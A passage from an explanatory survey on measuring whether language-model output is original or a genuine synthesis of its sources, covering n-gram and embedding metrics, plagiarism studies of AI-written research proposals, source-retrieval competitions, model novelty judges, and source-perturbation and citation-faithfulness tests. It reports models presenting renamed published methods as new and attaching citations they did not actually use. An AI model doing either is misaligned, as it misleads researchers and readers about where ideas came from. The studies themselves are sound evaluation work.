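Searching so much text quickly requires an index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, and the distance between them gives the count. The index covers 5 trillion tokens, and the program can count a phrase of any length in about 20 milliseconds. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index meant for even larger collections.

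These tools work only on text that someone has made available. A match shows that a phrase exists in the data, but not which documents influenced the output.

### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combined searches at many lengths into one score. For a given minimum length L, they count a word as unique if it does not belong to any run of L or more words that occurs in a large collection of web pages. The share of such words in a text x is its L-uniqueness, and the Creativity Index adds up the L-uniqueness over a range of lengths:

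$$\text{Creativity Index}(x) = \sum_{L} \text{uniq}(x, L)$$

For example, a ten-word text might contain one six-word run that occurs on the web and no other matching run of five or more words. Four of its ten words lie outside the run, so its uniqueness is 0.4 at L = 5 and L = 6. At L = 7 nothing matches, so its uniqueness is 1. Over these three lengths the index is 1.8 out of a possible 3.

Professional authors and historical figures scored 66% higher on average than models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat across novels, poems and speeches. When Lu and colleagues also counted near-verbatim matches, in which the words differ but have similar meanings, the gap for novels widened from 52% to 103%. This suggests that some of the models' phrases that had looked new were probably close rewordings of phrases on the web.

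The human texts came from accomplished writers, so the gap may be smaller or absent for ordinary prose. To score these texts fairly, Lu and colleagues had to remove web pages that contained or quoted them, because otherwise famous writers such as Hemingway would have scored close to zero. The index also gives too high a score to any model trained on private data, since the web collection lacks some of the text that the model could be copying. For GPT-4, the researchers addressed this by searching text generated by other recent models, and the human lead in novels was then 30%.

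### Originality and quality

A model can raise all of these scores by writing nonsense, because nobody is likely to have published the same nonsense before. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, therefore proposed a measure that also takes quality into account. Originality (o) is the share of n-grams that do not occur in the model's training data, for n from 4 to 6. Quality (q) is a rating by GPT-4o of how well the text does its task, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Novelty is the harmonic mean of the two:

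$$\text{novelty} = \frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

For a text with an originality of 0.8 and a quality of 0.4, the harmonic mean is 0.64/1.2, or about 0.53, while the ordinary average is 0.6. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers and is zero if either of them is, so gibberish scores zero even if it is completely original.

The team tested models from the OLMo and Pythia families, whose training data is public, on finishing stories, writing lines of poetry, and solving practical problems with everyday objects. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, produced less novel output on average than the reference answers. Larger models produced more novel output, mostly because its quality was higher. Making the models pick unlikely words more often raised originality, but beyond a certain point the loss of quality outweighed the gain.

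The paper concludes that models write less novel text than people do, but the reference stories came from TinyStories, a dataset that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated. The best base model came much closer to the references on the stories than on the other two tasks, so the comparison with people depends mainly on the poetry and the practical problems.

Instruction tuning, which trains a base model further to follow requests, raised both originality and quality in the one pair of models that Padmakumar and colleagues could compare. On the poetry task, the tuned model beat the reference lines. By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that training on human ratings lowered the Creativity Index by 30%. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they searched the models' own training data, while Lu's team searched the web, but one pair of models is too little evidence to settle the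 question.

However, adding a quality rating does not help to detect synthesis. If the training data resembled the three reports, the source-by-source version would score near the maximum for originality, and a judge would probably rate it highly for accuracy and clarity.

### What expert readers find creative

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested whether n-gram novelty matches professional writers' judgments of creativity. They took 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and had two OLMo models write 50 more from summaries of the same passages. Twenty-six professional writers then judged whether each expression the researchers had highlighted made sense on its own, fitted its context, and seemed original. The researchers counted an expression as creative only if it met all three conditions, and measured its n-gram novelty by how improbable it was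 given the phrases in the models' training data.

An increase of one standard deviation in novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer would find an expression creative. Even so, about 91% of the judgements on the most novel quarter of expressions were that they were not creative. That figure is high largely because the writers rated only about 7% of all expressions as original.

A more serious problem for the measure is that about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which makes a striking image out of familiar phrases.

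In the OLMo passages, the more novel an expression was, the less likely it was to fit its context. The human passages showed no such pattern. The team also tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, with only five passages each. The odds that a writer would find an expression creative were about half as high for these passages as for the human ones. GPT-5's phrase "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" scored very high for novelty but did not fit its context.

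These judgements were about phrases in fiction, so the study didn't test whether wording can reveal a new argument. There is little reason to expect wording to be more closely linked to originality in arguments, because a new argument can be made in ordinary words.

### Comparing meanings

Embeddings offer a way past exact wording. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and its developers train it to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The usual way to compare two vectors a and b is their cosine similarity:

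$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Report B and its restatement in the source-by-source version share no run of words longer than "with the", but an embedding model would probably place them close together. This is an advantage over counting n-grams for detecting close paraphrase.

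Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, applied the idea to whole training sets. They define novelty as one minus the cosine similarity between a text and the closest passage in the training data. Their program fetches the 100 most similar passages, compares them with the output piece by piece using a more precise model, and divides the result by the typical score of human text not in the training data. A score of 1 means the output is about as close to the training data as that human text is.

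They tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models, and found that the output resembled the training data over much longer stretches than n-gram searches had suggested. Instruction tuning made the output more novel, as it did in Padmakumar and colleagues' study.

Mistakes can still be scored as novel. Davydov and colleagues tried to prevent this on some tasks by keeping only correct answers, but one of their examples shows how hard that is. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, a tuned model answered that it could block the digestive system. The reference answer was that the gum passes through. The model's answer at best exaggerates a rare risk, yet it was counted as correct and scored as highly novel (0.51).

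Embeddings also handle negation badly. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. This example was unusually bad. In a larger set of sentences, the negation scored higher than a near-equivalent sentence about 23% of the time.

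Similarity scores can fail to reflect a negation, especially in long sentences. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one with two harmless words added, had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

This is a serious weakness for judging synthesis, which often depends on the direction of a finding. If Report C had found a fall in sycophancy instead of a rise, its embedding would probably have changed very little. A new conclusion also tends to concern the same subject as its sources, so it can look like a restatement of them. High similarity can still help find passages that may share an idea, and some plagiarism detectors use it this way, but someone then has to compare what the passages claim.

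Merrill and colleagues suggest that novelty of wording may set an upper limit on novelty of meaning, because copying someone's words normally copies their meaning too. This is true of a single copied run of words, but a passage can make a new claim by joining two copied runs with "because". Low overlap doesn't show that a passage makes a new claim. If 87% of the trigrams in a model's output are new, that shows at most that the model rarely reused the source's phrases, and the output could be either a synthesis or a close paraphrase.

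## Finding borrowed ideas in new wording

A model can reuse a published method but rename all its parts and share almost no phrases with the original paper. To catch this, a reviewer has to search for the likely source, then compare the two texts and decide whether the match is substantial. The search is easy when the user supplied the sources. But if the idea came from the training data, the source could be any of millions of papers, and a reviewer who doesn't find it can't tell the borrowed idea from a new one.

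### A blind comparison in 2024

For a while, the best evidence that models could come up with original research ideas was a blind comparison with human experts. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one proposal each. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. It expanded those into full proposals and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. A model then rewrote all the proposals, human and AI, in the same style so that reviewers could not easily tell them apart.

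Seventy-nine experts reviewed the proposals and rated the AI ones more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the human ones. On the review form, a 5 meant an idea differed from existing work but not by enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant the difference was probably enough. The human writers may have had better ideas than the ones they submitted, since 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot.

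The review form encouraged reviewers to search online for earlier work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers. But the average review took only 32 minutes, including the time to read about a thousand words and to give and justify five scores. Reviewers who gave a low novelty score had to name similar papers, while those who gave a high score did not have to show that no such papers existed. An idea whose source is hard to find would therefore tend to score well, and new terminology makes a source harder to find.

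### Experts who expected plagiarism

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave similar proposals to 13 experts and told them to look for the papers that the ideas came from. Of the 50 documents the experts judged, 36 were new proposals in their own fields, which Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si and colleagues' code. Four were AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten were example papers by The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up.

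The experts scored how closely each document's method resembled earlier work. Whenever they gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the authors of the supposed source and adjusted the score if the authors disagreed. They could not reach some of the authors, so they reported two counts:

| Score | Meaning | All documents with this score | Confirmed by source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method maps one-to-one onto one or two earlier papers | 9 (18%) | 7 (14%) |
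| 4 | Much of the method mixes two or three earlier papers | 9 (18%) | 5 (10%) |
| 3 | Some similarity, but no exact match with a few papers | 16 (32%) | – |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 (28%) | – |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 (4%) | – |

Gupta and Pruthi treated scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. By that standard, source authors confirmed plagiarism in 24% of the documents, and the figure rises to 36% with the unconfirmed cases.

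The best estimate is probably in between. In the study's full counts, six documents received a final score of 2 or 3 after source authors replied, so the authors apparently rejected the charge in six of the 18 cases they answered. If they had also confirmed two-thirds of the six unanswered cases, the rate would be 32%. With only 50 documents, sampling error alone could move it by more than ten percentage points either way.

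One of the confirmed cases shows how well new terms can hide a source. "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", one of Si and colleagues' four examples, proposes a way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answer. Each part of its method corresponds to a part of a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, who agreed with the charge. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly each pair of items is linked, becomes a "resonance graph" in the proposal. Reviewers in the original study had given the proposal an average overall score of 6 out of 10, just above the acceptance threshold at a major conference.

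Scores of 4 are harder to interpret. A method that mixes two or three papers reuses their ideas, but it could still be a synthesis if combining them leads to a claim found in none of them. The 14% with a confirmed 5 is probably the better starting point for estimating how often the models produced close paraphrase.

Even a paper that scores a 5 can combine some ideas from different papers. The AI Scientist's paper on DualDiff, a method for models that generate data by removing noise step by step, received a 5. DualDiff decides how much each of several networks contributes using the same gating mechanism as an earlier paper. But it also works at two resolutions, an idea that Gupta and Pruthi trace to a different paper. The AI Scientist ran 20 rounds of literature search while writing the DualDiff paper and never cited the paper with the gating mechanism.

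### What suspicion does to a judgement

Gupta and Pruthi told the experts their hypothesis, that model-written proposals contain significant traces of plagiarism, and added, "To support this thesis, please focus on identifying instances of strong plagiarism".

Experts with such instructions search harder, so they find sources that a hurried reviewer would miss. They may also be quicker to call a loose resemblance copying. Checking with source authors partly guards against this, and the six rejections suggest that the experts sometimes went too far. But source authors aren't neutral either, because people can easily see their own ideas in someone else's work. The experts could also choose which three of five proposals to judge, and may have picked those that looked familiar.

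The study may also have missed cases because the experts had limited time, and Gupta and Pruthi consider their figures a likely lower bound. A charge of copying is easier to check than a judgement of novelty, because anyone can read the paper that was allegedly copied.

A more serious problem is that nobody searched human proposals in the same way, so the study cannot show that models borrow more than researchers do. Si and colleagues collected 50 human proposals and dropped one because it was essentially a paraphrase of an existing paper's abstract, which they noticed without asking a team of experts to look for copying. Their reviewers also described several human ideas as small changes to known techniques. If experts looking for copying could also trace a quarter of the human proposals to earlier papers, the 24% would be more a feature of research proposals in general than of models. A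 fairer test would mix human and AI proposals, hide which is which, and tell every expert to look for sources.

The study also used an old model. All 40 proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Current models may borrow less, because they are better at searching the literature and reasoning about it. They may also borrow from more obscure papers, which would be harder to trace. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often a current model presents a known method as new, but it shows that blind expert review can miss such borrowing.

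### Why automatic checks missed the copies

Every proposal the experts read had passed an automatic check. Si and colleagues' program searched Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, kept the ten most relevant results, and asked Claude whether any was essentially the same as the proposal. According to Gupta and Pruthi, this filter removed only about 1% of proposals. That overstates the filter's effect, because Si and colleagues' figure of about 1% also includes proposals that the program rejected as infeasible.

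To find out where such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers. They then measured how many of the copies Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could catch:

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The copy and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The copy and a search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The copy alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

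They also tested OpenScholar, an AI search tool that covers 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, on 36 of the copies. Neither tool detected any of them. For the documents with confirmed plagiarism in the expert study, OpenScholar listed the true source once and Turnitin never did.

The table makes it possible to estimate how often the search succeeded:

$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{find source}) \times P(\text{recognize match} \mid \text{source found})$$

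If a model recognizes a match equally well whether it found the source itself or was given it, then Claude's search found the source about 58% of the time (0.513/0.888) and GPT-4o's about 77%. So both models missed more copies because they failed to find the source than because they failed to recognize the match.

The test included no original proposals, though, so a checker that labeled everything plagiarized would have scored 100%. These figures therefore don't show how many original proposals the models would have wrongly flagged. Gupta and Pruthi consider the test easier than real cases because each copy had a single source. But they also asked GPT-4o to disguise the copying so well that even an expert with both texts would miss it, which may have made the test harder.

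One copy renamed the parts of LongRecipe, a method for training models to handle longer texts, but repeated that the method extends the length limit from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and cuts the computing resources needed by 85%. Claude found the LongRecipe paper and pointed to the identical numbers as evidence of copying.

### Searching for several sources at once

A 2026 competition at PAN, a long-running series of text analysis competitions, tested the search for sources on its own. For the test documents, the organizers had models merge two to four related scientific articles into one new paper (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*). The competing systems had to find all the sources of each paper in a collection of 100,000 articles.

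Each model first merged the abstracts of two articles and shortened the result to about a third of its length, with instructions to make it read like a single piece of work. It then wrote a full paper from the short abstract and the two articles. If there were more sources, it merged them with the new paper one at a time in the same way.

The simplest score is recall at 10, the share of a paper's true sources that appear among a system's first ten results:

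$$R@10 = \frac{\text{number of true sources in the first ten results}}{\text{number of true sources}}$$

The best system, by a team called JLP, averaged 0.854. Its first hundred results contained 96% of the sources.

JLP's system searches for each sentence of the suspicious paper separately, in two ways. One search uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks articles by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The other compares the embedding of the sentence with those of paragraphs in the articles. The system then combines the rankings with a method called reciprocal rank fusion. In its usual form, an article d receives the score

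$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{s}\left(\frac{1}{k + r_1(d,s)} + \frac{1}{k + r_2(d,s)}\right)$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the article's positions in the two rankings for sentence s, and k is a constant, often 60. An article that comes fifth in both rankings for 20 sentences scores 20 × 2/65, or about 0.62. One that comes first in both for a single sentence scores only 2/61, or about 0.03. The method thus rewards articles that match many parts of the paper and gives little weight to a single coincidence.

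The team also tried longer queries, up to ten sentences or the whole paper, but single sentences worked best. This makes sense if most sentences draw on one source, because a whole-paper query mixes the vocabulary of all the sources. Most other systems often found the source that the model had merged last but missed the earlier ones, which had been rewritten more times. JLP's system was better at finding the earlier sources too.

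BM25 alone, with the whole paper as the query, reached a recall of 0.577, compared with 0.445 for a baseline that used only embeddings. Models tend to keep technical terms when they paraphrase, so these terms are useful in a search, even though they also make honest writing look copied in an overlap score.

Greiner-Petter and colleagues noticed that models rarely change numbers either, and they tested a baseline that matched only numbers. Its recall was just 0.170, probably because many articles share common numbers. As with LongRecipe, matching numbers seem better for confirming a suspected source than for finding one.

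### The effect of filtering

JLP's 0.854 applies to papers that the organizers had selected partly because their sources were traceable. The models produced 898 usable papers, and the organizers kept 200. After a filter on length, two models scored each remaining paper on criteria such as how many searchable clues it contained and whether it showed signs of more than one source. A third model used these scores to choose the final set, but it also avoided papers with overly obvious clues, so the set was not simply the easiest 200. Still, the selection must have removed most papers that had lost all trace of their sources.

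The organizers made a second dataset of 543 documents without this filter. For each one, they gave three articles to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and asked it to combine them into a new, original paper. Some queries in the first release were invalid, so the results below are the corrected ones. The organizers could not run the best system, JLP's, on this dataset because JLP did not submit its code. Mean reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first true source, averaged over all queries, so a system that always lists a true source first scores 1.

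| System | Recall at 10, main set | Recall at 10, second set | Mean reciprocal rank, main set | Mean reciprocal rank, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLP | 0.854 | not run | 0.976 | not run |
| Fsu-AIGC-Detector | 0.657 | 0.797 | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| FosuAI | 0.630 | 0.775 | 0.935 | 0.774 |
| ENGsTF (E5 + BM25) | 0.612 | 0.774 | 0.876 | 0.767 |
| BM25 baseline | 0.577 | 0.550 | 0.832 | 0.570 |

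These three teams' systems found more of the sources in the second set but ranked a true source first less often. Some papers in that set apparently kept a lot from their sources and others almost nothing. The higher recall may also be partly due to GPT-OSS, because most systems did comparatively well on its papers in the main set too.

The competition treats every generated paper as plagiarized, but some papers in the second set may contain real synthesis, which is roughly what the prompt asked for. Greiner-Petter and colleagues themselves doubt that all of them reuse enough material to count as plagiarism. Even a perfect search would not settle whether they do, because it would only identify which articles to compare.

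A failed search does not show that a paper is original in any useful sense. No system found any source for one paper in the main set. Its abstract was about digital health tools and mental well-being, but its sources included articles on turning stories into videos and on a type of image-recognition model. The organizers concluded that the language model had made it up.

### Models as judges of novelty

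Researchers who build systems for generating ideas often have another model judge how novel the ideas are. In *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash scores proposals from 1 to 5 on several kinds of novelty, including whether the method is new or a known one under another name. To check the judge, the researchers had it score 600 published papers and compared the results with scores derived from peer reviewers' comments. For the novelty of the problem and the method, the two scores were within one point for 94–97% of the papers and identical for 43–58%.

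The first of these ranges is limited evidence of the judge's accuracy. The reviewer-derived scores averaged close to 3, and a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every score of 2, 3 or 4. Gemini also derived the reference scores from the comments, so the same biases may have affected both sets of scores. All the papers were published, while the benchmark uses the judge on proposals written by models.

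*Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, avoided extreme scores on a set of 1,381 research ideas with human novelty ratings. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026), which introduced the set, found that models often reason about novelty much as experts do but still give inaccurate scores. A model that avoids extreme scores would be unlikely to give a 1 to a proposal that copies a paper outright.

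Models' judgments of novelty also depend on the instructions. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) paired highly rated conference papers that reviewers had praised for originality with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated in a single attempt. They told GPT-5.4 that reviewers had found one idea in each pair novel and the other not, and asked which was which. When they instead asked only which idea was novel, without mentioning reviewers, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the same pairs, and its accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points.

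Studies that compare model judges with experts reach very different results. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Over 5,000 gave usable ratings. No model judge's scores correlated with theirs above 0.35, on novelty or any other measure. The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, which the expert ratings did not support. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored them 6.67 and 4.36 out of 9, respectively.

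The gap was also large in a smaller study, *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026). Experts comparing research questions on how non-obvious they were agreed with each other 60% of the time, but with model judges as little as 22% of the time. They noted that many of the generated questions imitated how researchers describe a gap in the literature but were not very original. A judge that rewards such language would make the same mistake as a reader who takes new wording for a new idea.

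A third study is more favourable to model judges. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, found that a model judge's novelty scores differed from experts' by 1.70 points on average, while the experts' scores differed from each other's by 1.73. They acknowledge that this comparison may slightly favour the model, because they compared its scores with the experts' combined score but compared the experts with each other individually.

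A judge can agree with experts and still miss borrowed ideas. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study gave the "resonance graph" proposal a passing score, so a judge that agreed with them perfectly would have passed it too. To show that a judge can detect idea reuse, researchers would have to test it on a mix of proposals with known sources and proposals that only resemble earlier work.

*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem by having GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score AI-written proposals for conceptual novelty and literature novelty. For conceptual novelty, the judge sees only the proposal and decides whether it offers an interesting new perspective. For literature novelty, the judge compares the proposal's mechanism with those of related papers found by a search, and is supposed to give low marks for renaming a known mechanism or merely combining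 several. A skilfully reworded copy could score high on conceptual novelty but low on literature novelty, if the search finds the paper it copied.

Even then, the judge can draw the wrong conclusion. Sternlicht and colleagues gave their judges five abstracts of related work per idea, which helped some of them but made little difference to most. They examined ten cases in which a judge had been right until it was given the abstracts. In one, the judge had rated a combination of two concepts as novel, as the human reviewers did. After it was given papers that each presented one of the concepts, it described the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". It had correctly identified where the concepts came from, but none of the papers combined them.

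## Changing the sources to test for synthesis

The checks described so far compare a finished text with its possible sources. When a user has supplied the sources, an experimenter can also change them and have the model write again. If the conclusion depends on all the sources together, it should change when their combined content changes and stay the same when only their order changes. This test doesn't require judging whether the wording or the idea is new.

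### Shuffling and rebalancing

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, worked out the basic design. They treated the conclusion as a function of all the inputs. Each of n sources has a value z_j, such as how much a critic liked a film, and a weight α_j. A summary should roughly express the weighted average:

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j z_j$$

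The study used two kinds of summary for which the right verdict is available as a number. For each film, the website Rotten Tomatoes publishes the percentage of critics who liked it and a short consensus written by its staff. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, publishes a statistical analysis of the trials and a written summary. A range of systems, from small specialized ones to GPT-4, wrote both kinds of summary from the individual reviews or trial reports. Other programs then estimated how positive each film summary was and whether each medical summary reported a significant effect.

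The researchers shuffled each set of inputs up to 100 times (ten for GPT-4) to test whether order affected the summaries. Most systems' film summaries became noticeably more or less positive depending on the order. Some medical summaries switched between reporting an effect and reporting none. GPT-4 varied less than most systems.

To test for balance, they took films with mixed reviews and removed 10%, 20% and so on up to all of the positive reviews, then did the same with the negative ones. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the critics' verdicts that the summaries' tone accounts for:

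| System | R², original reviews | R², altered balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.457 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.551 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.572 |
| QT | 0.592 | 0.634 |

On the original reviews, GPT-4 did better than the website's staff, whose summaries had an R² of 0.697, but its score dropped far more than any other system's once the balance changed. DeYoung and colleagues suggest memorization as one possible cause, which seems plausible for GPT-4 because its prompt named the film. If GPT-4 had learned the film's reputation in training, that would have improved its score on the real reviews and hurt it on the altered ones.

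For the medical summaries, researchers removed enough trials from the reviews to reverse the overall result. GPT-4's summaries matched the new result 53% of the time, compared with 64% for unaltered reviews. This measurement is crude, because the program used to classify the summaries agreed with the statistics for only 69% of Cochrane's own summaries.

QT, which only copies representative sentences from its inputs, scored highest on altered reviews. It is also insensitive to input order by design. A good selection of quotations can reflect the balance of opinion without drawing any conclusion. A system can therefore pass both tests without synthesizing anything, so failing them is more informative than passing.

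A system can also pass with outside help. DeYoung and colleagues had each system write several different summaries, then kept the one whose tone was closest to the average they had predicted from the reviews. This raised Flan-T5-XL's R² from 0.611 to 0.769, but the improvement came from the calculation that picked the summary.

### The same questions for newer models

Evidence on whether the order of sources affects summaries is mixed. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports that moving left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning articles to the front barely affected news summaries by Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, typically changing their word overlap with reference texts by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But adding "not" can reverse a summary's verdict while barely changing its word overlap. According to *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025),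 Olabisi and Agrawal found that when they sorted tweets by dialect, summaries could favour whichever group came first.

Two runs on the same sources can also differ by chance. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) therefore repeats runs with the sources in the same order and attributes to order only the variation beyond what appears in those repeats.

In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) changed the content more drastically. They gave seven models the abstracts of the studies behind published medical meta-analyses, typically about 11 per meta-analysis, and asked for a conclusion. Then they negated the factual claims in every abstract and asked again. A panel of three models scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 for how well it matched the published one. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.16 with the real abstracts and 1.01 with the negated ones, and the other six models' scores also fell to about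 1.

Ha and colleagues count this as a failure because the models accepted false evidence. But the result also shows that the conclusions depended on the abstracts. The first score could not establish this, since Gemini scored 2.90 when it had only the title of the meta-analysis and reasoned step by step from memory. The test still provides little evidence about how the models combined the studies, because every abstract changed direction at once, and a model that restated just one of them would also have changed its conclusion.

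Sources that disagree are more revealing. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models 284 questions from Cochrane reviews, along with the underlying studies. The best model, DeepSeek V3, answered 62% correctly. The researchers also had DeepSeek answer each question from one study at a time. When fewer of the individual studies led DeepSeek to the right answer, the models were less accurate with all the studies supplied. One would expect this if models tend to adopt what individual studies report, although questions on which studies disagree are probably harder for people too.

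### An example with five trials

Suppose five equally large trials test a drug against migraine. Trials 1, 2 and 3 give patients 100 mg a day and find a benefit. Trials 4 and 5 give 25 mg and find none. The table shows what three systems might write about these results, and about two altered versions:

| System | Original results | Trial 3 now finds no benefit | Trials 3 and 4 exchange results |
|---|---|---|---|
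| Paraphrasing | Trials 1, 2 and 3 found a benefit; 4 and 5 did not. The evidence is mixed. | Trials 1 and 2 found a benefit; 3, 4 and 5 did not. The evidence is mixed. | Trials 1, 2 and 4 found a benefit; 3 and 5 did not. The evidence is mixed. |
| Counting | Most trials favour the drug. | Most trials found no benefit. | Most trials favour the drug. |
| Synthesizing | The drug works at 100 mg but apparently not at 25 mg. | The drug may work at 100 mg, but one of three trials at that dose found no benefit. | Dose does not explain the results, because trials at both doses disagree. |

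Reversing the result of Trial 3 exposes the paraphrasing system, which updates its sentence about the trials but gives an overall verdict that would fit almost any set of results. The counting system passes the test. Its statement that "most trials favour the drug" counts as a simple synthesis, though it requires only counting the trials on each side.

The exchange in the last column distinguishes a system that counts results from one that explains them. Three of the five trials still find a benefit, so the average is unchanged and the counting system should give the same answer. The synthesizing system should drop its explanation, because the exchange breaks the pattern that supported it. DeYoung and colleagues varied only the balance of the inputs, so their design could not detect this difference. Keeping the balance fixed while breaking a pattern would better test whether a system has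 built an argument.

Removing a single source is another natural test, but it can mislead. If Trial 5 is removed, Trial 4 still supports the conclusion about dose, even though the system may well have used both trials.

### Planted errors

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether small open models took their claims from the supplied sources or from memory. They gave the models five passages per question and had them answer with citations. They then replaced a fact from the answer, usually a date, with a false one everywhere in the passages, and asked again. If a model still gave the true fact, it had relied on memory rather than the passages.

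Between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The rate also depended on how wrong the planted date was. For the largest Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the date was off by two to five years and 17.6% when it was off by more than a century.

At first the researchers changed the text of the passages but not their titles. This roughly doubled the measured rates, because a model could read the true date in a title and seem to be remembering it. Anyone running such a test has to remove every trace of the original fact, which is hard with long documents.

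In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the planted date and the true one, and flagged that the source seemed wrong. The experiment had not allowed for this response, which is probably the best one to a false source because the reader learns both what the source claims and why to doubt it. An automatic test that allows only two outcomes would discard such answers as undecided.

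The same experiment shows that removing a passage is a weak test. Abbas and colleagues measured how much less probable a claim became when they deleted a passage, and tried to use this drop to tell whether the model had used the passage or relied on memory. Given one random claim of each kind, the method ranks them correctly 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Contradictions are harder to study in agents that find their own sources. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, had GPT-5 examine the complete logs of 100 research reports from each of two systems. GPT-5 found neglected contradictions or excessive reliance on one source in 10 reports by Open Deep Research and 23 by Step Deep Research. These rates could be low because few of the searches turned up conflicting sources. Planting a contradiction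 in every task would show how often an agent neglects one that is known to be there.

### Citations added afterwards

A model can write a sentence first and then look for a passage that fits, so a citation doesn't always show which source the sentence came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if its source supports the claim, and faithful if the model actually used that source. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

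In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated their test with 7-billion-parameter models. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a passage about a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon passage, even though the article on Ledger was still there.

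Planted words drew the citation in this way for 9–15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth based on other web pages. Three agents trained further with rewards for finding correct answers did no better than the model they started from.

The test needs a control, because a model might have cited the altered passage anyway. In one variant, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The new answers cited these passages 79–90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, so the planted words did not raise the citation rate. Wallat and colleagues had reported their rates without such a control.

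A citation that moves is good evidence that the model attaches citations partly by matching words, but weaker evidence about where the answer came from. The model may have learned the actor's name from the article and then put the wrong citation number after the sentence.

Abbas and colleagues tested that question more directly by planting errors. The four larger models still cited a source for 89–100% of the claims they made from memory. A sentence that cites two sources may therefore look like synthesis when the model used neither.

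### Answers that no single source contains

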